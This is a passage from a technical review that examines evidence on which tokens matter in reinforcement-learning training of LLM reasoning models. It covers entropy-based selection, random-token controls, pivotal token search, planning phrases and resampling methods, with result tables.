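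People have concluded from these experiments that training on a fifth of the tokens is enough, that it has to be the high-entropy fifth, that training on the remaining tokens does harm, and that the advantage grows with model size. Each conclusion needs separate evidence.

### Why confident tokens contribute little

Some of the result is to be expected from the mathematics of the policy gradient. When the model samples a token with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability pushes that token's logit up by 1 − p, as mentioned earlier, and every other token's logit down by that token's own probability. GRPO and DAPO then multiply all these pushes by the advantage. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, adds up the squares of the pushes and gets

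squared size of the push = 1 − 2p + Σ q²

where the sum runs over the probabilities q of all tokens in the vocabulary, including the sampled one. The average over the tokens that the model might sample is

average squared size = 1 − Σ q²

*DEEPO* (2026) derives this formula step by step and calls it a standard identity. The table applies it to a confident position and an uncertain one.

| Probabilities | Sampled token | How often | Squared size |
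|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | the likely one | 99% | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | the unlikely one | 1% | 1.96 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | average | | 0.0198 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | either | 100% | 0.5 |

The average at the uncertain position is about 25 times as large. The average squared size is never more than 1 − e^(−H), where H is the entropy, as *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) also shows, so it is at most 0.01 for the half of tokens with an entropy below 0.01.

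Suppose half of all positions have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, 30% have 0.9 and 0.1, and 20% have 0.5 and 0.5. This roughly fits the entropies measured in Qwen3-8B's responses. The average squared sizes of the gradient are 0.002, 0.18 and 0.5, so the confident half accounts for less than 1% of the total, the middle group for 35% and the uncertain fifth for 64%. A trainer could drop the confident half of the tokens and hardly change the gradient. Dropping the middle group as well, for 80% of tokens in all, would remove more of the gradient but still leave most of it.

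Confident positions also have a lower signal-to-noise ratio. In the two-token example, a leads to success 60 percentage points more often than b. If p is the probability of a, the average push on its logit is p(1 − p) × 0.6, which is 0.15 when both tokens have a probability of 0.5 and 0.006 when they have 0.99 and 0.01. The useful part of the update is about 25 times smaller at the confident position. The random part is only about five times smaller, because its average squared size falls about 25 times and its typical size is the square root of that average. This is one possible reason why leaving out confident tokens could improve training rather than just do no harm.

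However, the argument covers only the gradient on the logits, and the same gradient there can change the parameters by different amounts depending on the network. A large gradient is also not necessarily useful. The choice between c and d is as uncertain as the one between a and b and produces equally large gradients, but all of its gradient is noise. The formula explains why training on low-entropy tokens alone should teach a model little, but not which high-entropy tokens matter.

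The second row of the table shows an exception, in which the model samples a very unlikely token at a position where it is confident. The push is then about twice as large as at the even choice (nearly four times as large when squared), but selecting by entropy leaves such tokens out because the entropy there is low. This may make training more stable, since *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that giving too much weight to low-probability tokens can destabilize it, but it may also prevent the model from learning from unlikely tokens that are useful.

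### Is any fifth of the tokens enough?

If training on a random subset of tokens works as well as training on all of them, the success of a chosen subset does not show that its tokens are special. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, tested this with the Qwen3-8B base model. In their first set of experiments, training on a random 20% of the tokens gave an average accuracy of 42.60%, compared with 43.55% for training on all tokens.

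These quick trials used 40% of the training data and only part of each benchmark. In a second set with the full data and full benchmarks, the averages were 33.70% for the random fifth of tokens and 34.39% for all tokens. Scores are not comparable between the two sets, but within each set the random fifth came close to all tokens.

If each token has the same chance of selection, the average over the selected tokens is, for all practical purposes, an unbiased estimate of the average over all tokens. The selection therefore adds noise but does not, on average, push the model in a different direction. In their main version, Li and colleagues divide the loss by the number of selected tokens, so each selected token counts five times as much as in full training. Wang's team does not rescale the loss this way, so the total update in their experiments was smaller as well as more selective.

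Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more general rule in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*. They multiply each selected token's loss by 1/π, where π is the token's probability of being selected. A token selected half the time counts double when selected, so its average contribution is unchanged. However, the average square of its contribution rises by a factor of 1/π, so it doubles when half the tokens are selected at random and increases fivefold when a fifth are.

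The LinkedIn team compared ordinary GRPO with three methods that leave out tokens. The first kept a random half of the tokens. The second kept only the tokens before a random cutoff in each response, and gave later tokens more weight to make up for their lower chance of being kept. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the 900th would be kept about one time in ten and then given a weight of about ten, ignoring a minimum length that the team set. The third always kept the first half and did not correct for the missing tokens. The figures are accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals from five training runs.

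| Model and test | All tokens | Random half | Random cut | First half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 76.8 ± 0.3 | 76.8 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 1.0 | 63.3 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 25.7 ± 1.7 | 24.5 ± 0.9 | 23.6 ± 1.4 | 19.0 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.2 ± 1.1 | 20.7 ± 1.0 | 20.1 ± 1.8 | 15.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 61.0 ± 3.1 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 9.3 | 36.1 ± 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 25.9 ± 2.7 | 19.0 ± 6.6 | 17.0 ± 7.9 | 3.7 ± 7.6 |
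| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 12.6 ± 2.0 | 11.6 ± 5.1 | 12.2 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 7.1 |

The intervals for the random half overlap those for full training in every row. For Qwen3-8B the scores are also close, which makes its results the best evidence that a model can learn from a subset of its tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the random half scored seven points lower. The intervals there overlap only because they are wide, so the result is compatible with either no loss or a considerable one.

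The choice of subset still matters, since always training on the first half was clearly worse for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues similarly found that training only on the first fifth of each response left accuracy near zero, and that training only on the last fifth worked better but stayed well below full training. A random subset avoids this problem because it eventually includes every part of the response.

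In the experiments by Li and colleagues, training on a random fifth of the tokens lagged behind on the training reward, but most of the gap disappeared in the held-out tests. That is less damage than one might expect from the extra gradient noise, so final accuracy seems to react only weakly to such noise in this setting. This makes final accuracy a poor measure of whether one method of choosing tokens gives somewhat better credit than another.

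Leaving out tokens does not necessarily save much computation either. The model still processes the ignored tokens, so selecting scattered tokens, whether at random or by entropy, does not shorten the text. For Qwen3-8B, training on the random half took as much memory and time as ordinary GRPO. The random cut does shorten the text, and it reduced peak memory by 18% and the time for the training computations by 29%.

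### Is the high-entropy fifth special?

Li and colleagues also trained on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, using the same set-up as their second random control. The table shows accuracy in percent and the variation between repeated runs.

| Tokens in the update | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 ± 0.9 | 34.2 ± 1.1 | 25.7 ± 1.4 | 71.8 ± 1.3 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
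| Random 20% | 8.1 ± 1.0 | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 22.9 ± 1.5 | 70.9 ± 1.1 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 33.7 ± 0.5 | 27.5 ± 1.5 | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |

Training on only the high-entropy tokens gave the same average score as training on all tokens, and less than one point more than training on a random fifth of them. It did better on the easier MATH problems and worse on AIME, whereas Wang's team reported its largest gains on AIME. Selecting tokens by entropy had no clear overall advantage here.

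Li's experiment differed from Wang's in several ways. Li's team limited responses to 8,192 tokens, less than half of Wang's limit, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the solution character for character in the required format. They chose the highest-entropy fifth of tokens within each response instead of within the batch, and gave the selected tokens more weight. They also switched off the part of DAPO that replaces problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail. When trained on all tokens, their model solved about 6% of AIME problems, while Wang's, which started from the same base model, solved 25% to 33%. Selection by entropy might have a different effect on a model that can already solve more of these problems.

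Training on low-entropy tokens, by contrast, worked badly in both studies. When Li and colleagues trained on the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy, accuracy stayed very low on most measures and responses became extremely short. Wang and colleagues had found that training on the lowest 80% markedly reduced performance. Because the studies agree despite their different set-ups, this is the best-supported difference between high- and low-entropy tokens. The size of the gradients would also lead one to expect it.

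The random control's result is consistent with high-entropy tokens carrying most of reinforcement learning's effect on reasoning. A random fifth of all tokens contains about a fifth of the high-entropy ones, or 4% of all tokens, and Li's main version weights each selected token five times as much. High-entropy tokens therefore have the same share of the average update as in full training, and they could supply nearly all of the useful signal in both cases. However, the control casts doubt on the need to select them, at least for models of this size.

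Both random controls used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At that size, Wang's team also found no real advantage to training on only the high-entropy tokens over training on all tokens. The large gains came at 14 and 32 billion parameters, where neither study compared high-entropy tokens with random ones.

### A different kind of entropy

Li focused on another measure, attention entropy. A language model processes each position by giving weights to the text so far, and attention entropy measures how widely these weights spread. It is low if the model draws mainly on a few earlier tokens and high if it draws a little on many. The team calculated it in one middle layer and corrected it for text length.

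Attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, correlated only weakly with uncertainty about the next token (−0.19 across 97,995 tokens). Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" were often hard to predict although the model attended to only a few earlier tokens. The reverse was often true of "divide" and "minus".

The team calls the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy "anchors" and the 20% with the highest "explorers". Training only on anchors was stable and averaged 31.72%, lower than the 33.70% for random tokens. Training only on explorers collapsed in five of eight runs, and the average over all eight was 22.10%.

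The three explorer runs that survived reached 12.3% on AIME, about twice the score of full training. Li and colleagues take this as a hint that explorers contain useful information about hard problems. This evidence is weak because they selected the runs after seeing which had succeeded, and full training might also look better if they counted only its best runs.

Their best results came from reweighting all tokens without excluding any. The update favoured tokens with low attention entropy at first and shifted towards those with high entropy later. This raised the average from 34.39% to 37.15%, or to 37.40% when the team calculated attention entropy in an earlier layer. Reversing the order gave an average of 36.85%, but only 3.8% on AIME.

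The gain of about three points is larger than the variation between runs, which suggests that some weightings improve on uniform credit even for a model of this size, although weighting by next-token entropy did not. The best weights also changed during training, and this is evidence against a fixed division into useful and useless tokens.

### Do the remaining tokens do harm?

Wang and colleagues found that, compared with training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, training on all tokens notably reduced accuracy in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and training on only the top 10% reduced it slightly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, using 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the tokens made little difference. If including low-entropy tokens does harm, it does so only in the larger models.

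The team suspects that low-entropy tokens interfere with exploration, the variety of solutions the model tries during training. Average entropy over all positions stayed highest when the update used the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and it was lower with 10%, 50% or all of the tokens. Rewarding a token that already has a probability of 0.95 makes the model even more certain, so many such updates could plausibly narrow its choices. But entropy and accuracy both changed with the selection, and the experiment did not change one while holding the other fixed, so higher entropy could be a side effect of something else that helped.

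A smaller experiment in *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It used a different selection rule from Wang's team, choosing the 10% of tokens whose predicted probabilities differ most from the average of a group. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 43.1% before training and 57.5% after GRPO on all tokens. It scored 66.2% after training on only the selected 10%, and still scored 60.6% after training on only the other 90%.

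Training on only the 10% or only the 90% of tokens worked better than training on all of them. The 10% gave the best result, but its lead over full training doesn't prove that the 90% do harm, because the same reasoning would prove that the 10% do harm too. More likely, leaving out tokens had some general benefit, perhaps because it made the updates smaller, or the full-training run was a poor one. Either could also have contributed to Wang's results, since leaving out 80% of the tokens without rescaling the loss also reduces the total update.

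To separate these effects, researchers would have to leave out random tokens when training a large model and match the size of the updates. Without that comparison, harm from the low-entropy tokens is only one possible explanation for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter results.

### Does the advantage grow with model size?

Averaged over the six tests, training on only the high-entropy tokens beat training on all tokens by 0.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 3.0 at 14 billion and 4.1 at 32 billion. The gain grew with model size, but this trend is based on three sizes from a single family of models. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to benefit from more exploration. They also caution that other settings might need a different share of tokens from the 20% that worked in theirs.

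Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separately tested the 80/20 rule at the larger model sizes in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. The team, led by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, used the rule as one of the baselines that its own method was meant to beat. It trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the same 14-billion-parameter model that Wang used, and Qwen2.5-32B, which is older than the corresponding model in Wang's experiments.

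Some runs made eight updates per batch of responses. Their closest comparison is Clip-Higher, which uses all tokens and has the same raised upper clipping limit as DAPO. Other runs were on-policy, meaning the model trained only on responses from its current version, and their comparison is GRPO. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five maths tests.

| Model | Training | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
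|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | eight updates per batch | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | on-policy | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | eight updates per batch | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | on-policy | 48.6 | 50.7 |

Training on only the high-entropy tokens matched full training in three comparisons and beat it by about two points in the fourth, where the gains on AIME were larger, at 4.0 points for 2024 and 6.0 for 2025. With eight updates per batch, however, the same model did slightly worse on both years' problems when trained on only high-entropy tokens. The results again support the claim that a fifth of the tokens can be enough, this time for larger models, but they do not reproduce the three-point gain at 14 billion parameters.

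The measured gain from selecting tokens by entropy depends heavily on the baseline. With eight updates per batch, selection scores more than four points above plain GRPO, which reached 51.1% at 14 billion parameters and 47.3% at 32 billion. Clip-Higher scores about the same as selection while using all tokens, so the looser clipping limit probably explains most of that gain.

Huang and colleagues report each method's best score during training. This tends to favour methods whose scores fluctuate more, and it hides any difference in how well the methods maintain their scores later in training. The table also has no uncertainty intervals, so it is unclear whether the two-point difference at 32 billion parameters would recur in another run.

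Huang's team may have disagreed with Wang's team because it allowed at most 8,192 tokens per response. In the earlier experiments, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on high-entropy tokens wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem on average. If much of their advantage came from longer reasoning, the limit would have removed it.

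## Is entropy the right way to find the tokens that decide an answer?

The two positions in the two-token example have the same entropy (0.69), so selecting tokens by entropy can't distinguish the choice that matters from the one that doesn't. Entropy is still relevant, because if the model was almost certain what to write at a position, it was unlikely to make a different choice there that could have changed the result. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an upper limit on how much information a token and the outcome can provide about each other.

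### What the outcome reveals about a token

Suppose someone learns whether a response succeeded before reading it. The chance that it begins with *a* rises from 50% to 80% if it succeeded and falls to 20% if it failed. The chance that *c* comes second stays at 50% in both cases.

The KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones is 0.19 for the first token, whether the response succeeded or failed, and zero for the second. The average of this divergence over the possible outcomes is the mutual information between the token and the outcome. It also equals the uncertainty about the token that disappears once the outcome is known:

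information = entropy of the token − average entropy of the token given the outcome

For the first token, this is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19, and for the second, 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. Entropy is never negative, so the information can't exceed the token's entropy. It equals the token's entropy only if you can tell from the outcome which token the model wrote, for example if a always led to success and b always led to failure. A position therefore needs high entropy to have a large average effect on the outcome, but it can also have high entropy and no effect, as the second token does.

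### How loose the limit is

The information also can't exceed the uncertainty about the outcome, which is at most 0.69 if the answer is either right or wrong. In the Qwen3-8B responses described earlier, the top fifth of positions began at an entropy of 0.672, so at nearly all of them more entropy would not raise the limit. The limit is lower at positions where the model is confident, but it is no reason to prefer an entropy of 2 to one of 0.7.

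This 0.69 is also the limit for all the tokens of a response together. By the chain rule for information, what successive tokens reveal about the outcome adds up, on average, to no more than the initial uncertainty about it. A response of 1,000 tokens might contain 200 with an entropy of at least 0.7. Their entropies add up to at least 140, but the information they give about the outcome adds up to at most 0.69 on average, or about half a percent of 140. Most high-entropy tokens must therefore reveal almost nothing about whether the answer will be right. This agrees with the VinePPO experiments, in which most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success.

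The limit applies to the average over all tokens the model might write at a position, and single tokens can exceed it. Suppose a model continues a calculation correctly with a probability of 0.99 and then succeeds 80% of the time. With a probability of 0.01, it makes a slip and always fails. The entropy is only 0.06, and the token gives on average about 0.02 of information about success, but a slip lowers the chance of success from 79% to zero. He and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover such cases. A search for the token that ruined a particular solution could therefore miss it by skipping positions where the model was confident.

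He et al. also compared token entropies in correct and incorrect responses. The two distributions were almost identical at low entropies, but incorrect responses had more tokens with very high entropy. As they note, this comparison does not measure the information in the formula, because entropy doesn't depend on which token the model then wrote. Hard problems could produce the same pattern by making the model both more uncertain and more often wrong.

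Their training results are also a weak test of the limit. In correct responses, training on tokens with below-average entropy took 5.5 times as many steps as training on the others to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024. But we would expect slower training anyway, because gradients are smaller at positions where the model is confident.

The team's own method, HAPO, keeps all tokens and slightly enlarges the advantage where entropy is above average. At the chosen settings, no token's advantage changes by more than 10%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HAPO averaged 48.6% on six maths tests, compared with 47.2% for DAPO and 47.9% for training on the top fifth of tokens by entropy. That result used an adjustment strength of 0.2. When the team raised the strength to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1, the averages were 47.3%, 47.8%, 47.1% and 47.6%. These irregular changes suggest that chance could account for much of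 HAPO's lead.

### Replacing a token and resampling

In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to compare figures in the annual reports of Chinese companies, then tested single tokens by replacing them. The model reads two passages, each containing a number, and decides whether the numbers refer to the same fact.

The researchers designed their test to avoid selecting tokens just because the model is uncertain which synonym to use, as can happen when selecting by entropy. In one of their examples, the model's main candidates for the next token were "company" and "company's". The entropy was high, but the choice made no real difference to the meaning.

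1. The model answers the question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. The program selects the five positions in the response with the highest entropy.
3. At each position, it substitutes the three most probable alternatives, one at a time.
4. The model writes ten continuations after each substitute, at a temperature of 0.7.
5. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one substitute, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer from the original one.

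This takes 5 × 3 × 10 = 150 continuations per response. In one response, the forks included "2024" versus "2023" as the date of a figure, and "different" versus "consistent" in the final comparison.

The forks also varied with how the team had trained the model. After fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning, they included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating income". After reinforcement learning alone, words such as "but", "if" and "because" were more typical. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the steps of the task from the worked solutions. But "different" and "not" may just be the words the model uses to state its verdict, so that replacing them changes the answer however good the earlier reasoning was.

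The test removes false alarms such as "company's", but it can't find decisive tokens outside the five candidates selected by entropy. It also lacks a control in which the model continues from the original token. Suppose the model answers "no" in 60% of sampled continuations, whichever synonym it uses, but the original response happened to end in "yes". Most continuations from a substitute would then end in a different answer from the original, and the test would probably flag the token even though it had no effect.

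Chance also affects the result, because each substitute gets only ten continuations. If the true rate of changed answers is 40% for each of the three substitutes, at least one will exceed the 50% threshold about 42% of the time. More precise tests require many more continuations. To measure the change in success across one token with a standard error of five percentage points, a researcher might need 200 continuations from the prefix before it and 200 from the prefix after it. Doing this for every token in a 1,000-token response would take about 200,000 continuations.

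Microsoft's researchers had already used a less compute-intensive search when they trained the Phi-4 model in 2024. They looked for what they called pivotal tokens, which raise or lower the chance of success by more than a set amount. The search estimates this chance at the beginning and end of a stretch of text by sampling continuations. If the two estimates differ enough, it splits the stretch in two and repeats this on each part until it reaches single tokens. With one decisive token among 1,000, this requires estimates at about a dozen prefixes instead of all 1,001.

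Pivotal token search does not use entropy, so it can find decisive tokens at positions where the model was confident. However, it can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If a model makes a sign error and soon afterwards a second error that corrects it, the chance of success may be the same before and after the stretch containing both, so the search does not examine the tokens within it. The Phi-4 team used the tokens it found to build training pairs for DPO, each consisting of one prefix with a better and a worse next token. The preference in such a pair applies to a single token, whereas DPO usually compares whole responses.

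### Phrases that plan a solution

A different idea is to separate words that steer the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach", from words that carry out a step, such as "so we add 5 to both sides". Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) call these planning tokens and execution tokens in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*.

They collected all phrases of three to five words from a large number of correct solutions. They then used another model to represent each phrase's meaning as a list of numbers, and grouped phrases with similar meanings. For each group, they counted the solutions that contained at least one of its phrases, and kept the 20% of groups with the highest counts. They label every token in a phrase from these groups as a planning token and all other tokens, including formatting, as execution tokens.

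The idea is that planning phrases should appear in many solutions but only rarely within each one. The three steps check only whether a phrase appears in many solutions, so a common phrase with no role in planning could also get onto the list. When the team removed a random 30% of the phrases, the training curves kept the same shape. This suggests that a few missing phrases do not matter, but it does not show that every phrase on the list belongs there.

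Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that high entropy doesn't reliably indicate a token's function, since many high-entropy tokens only reflect different ways of wording the same thing.

The 10% figure makes entropy look like a worse guide than it is, because planning tokens are rare. Suppose 30% of all tokens have high entropy, 4% of all tokens belong to planning phrases, and 60% of those planning tokens have high entropy. Planning tokens then make up 8% of the high-entropy group, twice their share of the whole text. Even if every planning token had high entropy, they would make up only about 13% of the group.

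It is also unclear how often planning phrases decide an answer, because the team did not replace them and resample. Its evidence comes from training, including an analysis in which GPT-4o sorted failed solutions by type of error. During reinforcement learning, the number of planning and strategy errors fell more than the number of other errors.

The team's training method, HICRA, raises each planning token's advantage by 20% of its absolute value. Averaged over six maths tests, it beat GRPO by about two to four percentage points on four versions of Qwen. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the average gain was only half a point, and two of the six scores fell.

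As well as directing credit to particular tokens, HICRA increases the total credit that planning phrases receive. If a planning phrase appears in two responses, one with an advantage of +0.5 and the other −0.5, HICRA gives it +0.6 in the first and −0.4 in the second. The total is +0.2, compared with zero under GRPO, so the model learns to use planning phrases more often even if they make no difference to success. The gains may therefore come from more planning overall rather than from better identifying which planning tokens helped.

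### Tokens the model was unlikely to write

Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the possible next tokens, not on which one the model chose. Huang and colleagues argue that some of the most valuable tokens are ones with a low probability, such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning. They found that GRPO gradually suppresses these words where they are unlikely, until the model writes "wait" mostly where it already gives the word a high probability.

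Most low-probability tokens are noise, however. The team's examples are words like "cost" and "fine" in the middle of a mathematical argument. The filter therefore discards any token whose probability is less than 2% of the most probable token's. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9, the cut-off is 0.018, so the filter keeps a "wait" at 0.03 and discards a "cost" at 0.001.

The filter relies on a difference in averages. Among candidates with a probability below 0.1, the words the team considered useful had a higher average probability throughout training than those it considered irrelevant. The two groups overlap, so a fixed cut-off will keep some noise and discard some useful words. The team chose the example words by their meaning and did not test whether those words changed the answer.

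The training method Lp-Reg protects tokens that pass the noise filter and are among the least probable 1% in the batch, but only in responses with a negative advantage. It adds a penalty that becomes large if such a token's probability gets close to zero. On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg averaged 60.2% on five maths tests, compared with about 57.5% for both GRPO and training on the top fifth of tokens by entropy. Without the noise filter, training collapsed.

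Huang and colleagues also applied the same penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy, and this did not improve accuracy. Using the same penalty makes this a more direct comparison of low probability and high entropy than most. But the penalty is meant to protect tokens that are close to disappearing, and a token at a high-entropy position may have a probability of 0.3 and not need protection. The result therefore shows that low probability is the better criterion for this kind of protection, but not that improbable tokens decide more answers.

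### Why do papers disagree about high-entropy words?

Huang and colleagues compared the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability and the 1% with the highest entropy in text that Qwen3-14B-Base generated at the first step of training. "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" were common in the low-probability group, while the high-entropy group consisted mainly of line breaks and terms such as "sqrt" and "times". In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, by contrast, words like "wait" and "however" had some of the highest entropies, and parts of mathematical expressions had some of the lowest.

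Different ways of counting could explain much of this. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* ranked common words by their average entropy. Huang and colleagues showed the words that occurred most often within the top 1%, which favours words that are frequent everywhere. Suppose "wait" occurs 100 times and has very high entropy in 60 of those places, while a line break occurs 10,000 times and has very high entropy in 500. "Wait" has the higher average, but line breaks appear more than eight times as often among the tokens with very high entropy.

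The models differed as well. The 80/20 word list came from Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained in long reasoning. A base model has seen mathematics in many notations and may be unsure which one to use next. The planning-phrase experiments partly support this explanation. The entropy of execution tokens often fell sharply early in reinforcement learning, but this phase was short or missing in models that were strong from the start. The effect is probably limited, though, because most high-entropy positions stayed the same throughout the 80/20 training run.

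Temperature is a less likely cause of the disagreement. A lower temperature reduces entropy at most positions at once, so it should change the entropy values more than their ranking. Applying both counting methods to the same responses would show how much of the disagreement is real.

### Combining probability and entropy

*Which Tokens Matter?* tries to reconcile two pieces of advice that seem to conflict: to train on high-entropy tokens, and to keep low-probability tokens from dominating the update. Low-probability tokens occur mostly at high-entropy positions, so following one piece of advice can mean ignoring the other. The paper's solution is the Relative Surprisal Index (RSI), which compares how surprising a token was with how surprising the model's choices at that position are on average:

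RSI = 1 + log p / H

Here p is the probability of the sampled token and H is the entropy. The index is zero if the token was as surprising as the average choice, positive if it was less surprising, and negative if it was more surprising. The table gives some values for positions with two possible tokens.

| Probability of the sampled token | Probability of the other token | Entropy | RSI |
|---|---|---|---|
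| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | −6.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.06 | −81 |

The training method keeps only tokens whose index is within an interval around zero. It drops predictable tokens, whose index is near 1, and extremely surprising ones, whose index is large and negative. The interval extends further below zero than above it because the index can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit.

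The paper derives the index from the gradient. Slightly changing the logit of the sampled token changes both the entropy and the size of the gradient, and 1/RSI is the ratio of their relative changes. The calculation is sound, but it does not take the outcome of the response into account. Going from this ratio to the claim that tokens near zero are the most useful for training is a heuristic step that only experiments can support.

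On the AIME and AMC competitions, selection by RSI improved on GRPO by two to three percentage points for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The responses also became shorter, so extra reasoning can't explain these gains, though it might explain the gains from training on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. However, the method divides the loss by the number of selected tokens, which gives each of them more weight than in GRPO and could account for some of the gain.

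RSI and the low-probability criterion can classify the same token differently. Suppose the model writes "wait", which had a probability of 0.03, while two alternatives had 0.9 and 0.07. The noise filter of Huang and colleagues keeps this token as potentially valuable. Its RSI is about −8, so any interval that starts above −8 excludes it.

In an incorrect response, the two methods still have a similar effect, because leaving "wait" out of the update also avoids penalizing it. They differ more in a correct response, where GRPO with Lp-Reg reinforces the word and selection by RSI does not.

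### Choosing a criterion

| Criterion | What it measures | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | uncertainty about the next token | almost none | whether the choice affects the answer, and rare slips at confident positions |
| Low probability with a noise filter | how unlikely the written token was | almost none | decisive tokens that were likely |
| RSI | how surprising the token was for its position | almost none | whether the choice affects the answer |
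| Planning phrases | membership in a common phrase that steers a solution | grouping phrases from many solutions in advance | decisive numbers and steps of calculation |
| Substitution at high-entropy positions | how often the final answer changes | 150 continuations per response in the version above | decisive tokens at other positions |
| Pivotal token search | change in the chance of success | many continuations from each tested prefix | opposite effects that cancel within a stretch |

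Entropy, low probability and RSI all depend only on the model's next-token probabilities. In the two-token example, these are 0.5 and 0.5 at both positions, so no formula based on them alone can show that a matters and c does not. Adding the trained model's probabilities, as studies of divergence do, shows where training changed the model but not whether the change affected the answer.

Resampling distinguishes a from c because the success rate differs between a and b but not between c and d. Resampling usually takes too much compute for training on millions of responses, and a criterion that needs less may be good enough if it improves the results.

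A sensible compromise for studying which tokens decide answers is to use entropy to choose candidate tokens and then resample from those. Researchers should also test a random selection of the remaining positions, because otherwise they can't know how many decisive tokens they have missed.

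## When does analysis need a unit larger than a token?

Researchers who search for decisive tokens assume that a single token can have the property they are looking for. This assumption holds for quantities whose value for a response is the sum of the values for its tokens. Other properties, such as the correctness of an argument, belong to a longer stretch of text.

### What adds up along a response

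Entropy and KL divergence add up along a response, as log-probability does, but the terms of their chain rules are averages over prefixes:

entropy of the response = Σ average entropy of the next token

KL(p‖q) of the response = Σ average KL(p‖q) of the next token

The sums are over positions, and the averages are over prefixes generated by the model (model p for the divergence). A response that has already ended contributes zero.

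Suppose a model begins with a or b with equal probability. It stops after a, but after b it adds c or d with equal probability. The entropy at the first token is 0.69. The entropy at the second token is 0 after a and 0.69 after b, for an average of 0.35. The first token's entropy and this average add up to 1.04, which is also the entropy of the three complete responses, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

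In the three-token example from the discussion of DPO, where the success rate rose from 50% to 73%, the divergences at each token add up to the divergence over whole responses. The trained model's divergence from the reference model is 0.04 at the first token and zero at the second. At the final answer it is 0.05 after *a* and 0.11 after *b*, which averages 0.07 because the trained model writes *a* in 64% of responses. These add up to 0.11. Averaging the log-ratios of whole responses gives the same result, 0.73 × 0.38 − 0.27 × 0.62 = 0.11.

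A single response supplies only one prefix per position, so its summed token entropies are a rough estimate of the model's entropy on that prompt. Training software tends to report the average entropy per token, which can fall while the total rises. If responses grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and the average drops from 0.3 to 0.2, the total rises from about 300 to about 800.

### What does not add up

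Two responses can share almost every token and differ in correctness:

- "The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes, so it arrives at 10:15."
- "The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes, so it arrives at 10:05."

Two others can share few tokens and make the same argument, here that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

- "Write the numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1. They add up to 2(m + n + 1)."
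- "Sort each pile into pairs. Both have one object left over, and the two leftovers form a pair."

Whether the arrival time is wrong depends on the departure time and the duration as well as on the last few tokens. If the train had left at 9:30, 10:05 would be right. Honesty can depend on even more of the text. "The drug worked in the first trial" may be true, but a response that says this and leaves out a failed second trial is misleading, even though none of its tokens is false.

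The chance of a correct answer changes from token to token, and these changes add up to the total change, but the size of each one depends on which model writes the rest of the response, not on the text alone. In the three-token example, a better model might have recovered from b and succeeded as often as after a.

### Resampling whole sentences

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence as its unit for studying long chains of reasoning. A sentence often expresses a complete step, while a token rarely does and a paragraph may mix several. The study used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It took one correct and one incorrect response to each of ten MATH problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

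For each sentence, the model writes 100 continuations starting just before it, which replace it with a new sentence, and 100 starting just after it, which keep it. The researchers discard continuations in which the new sentence means nearly the same as the original. They then compute the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in the remaining replacement continuations and in those that keep the original sentence.

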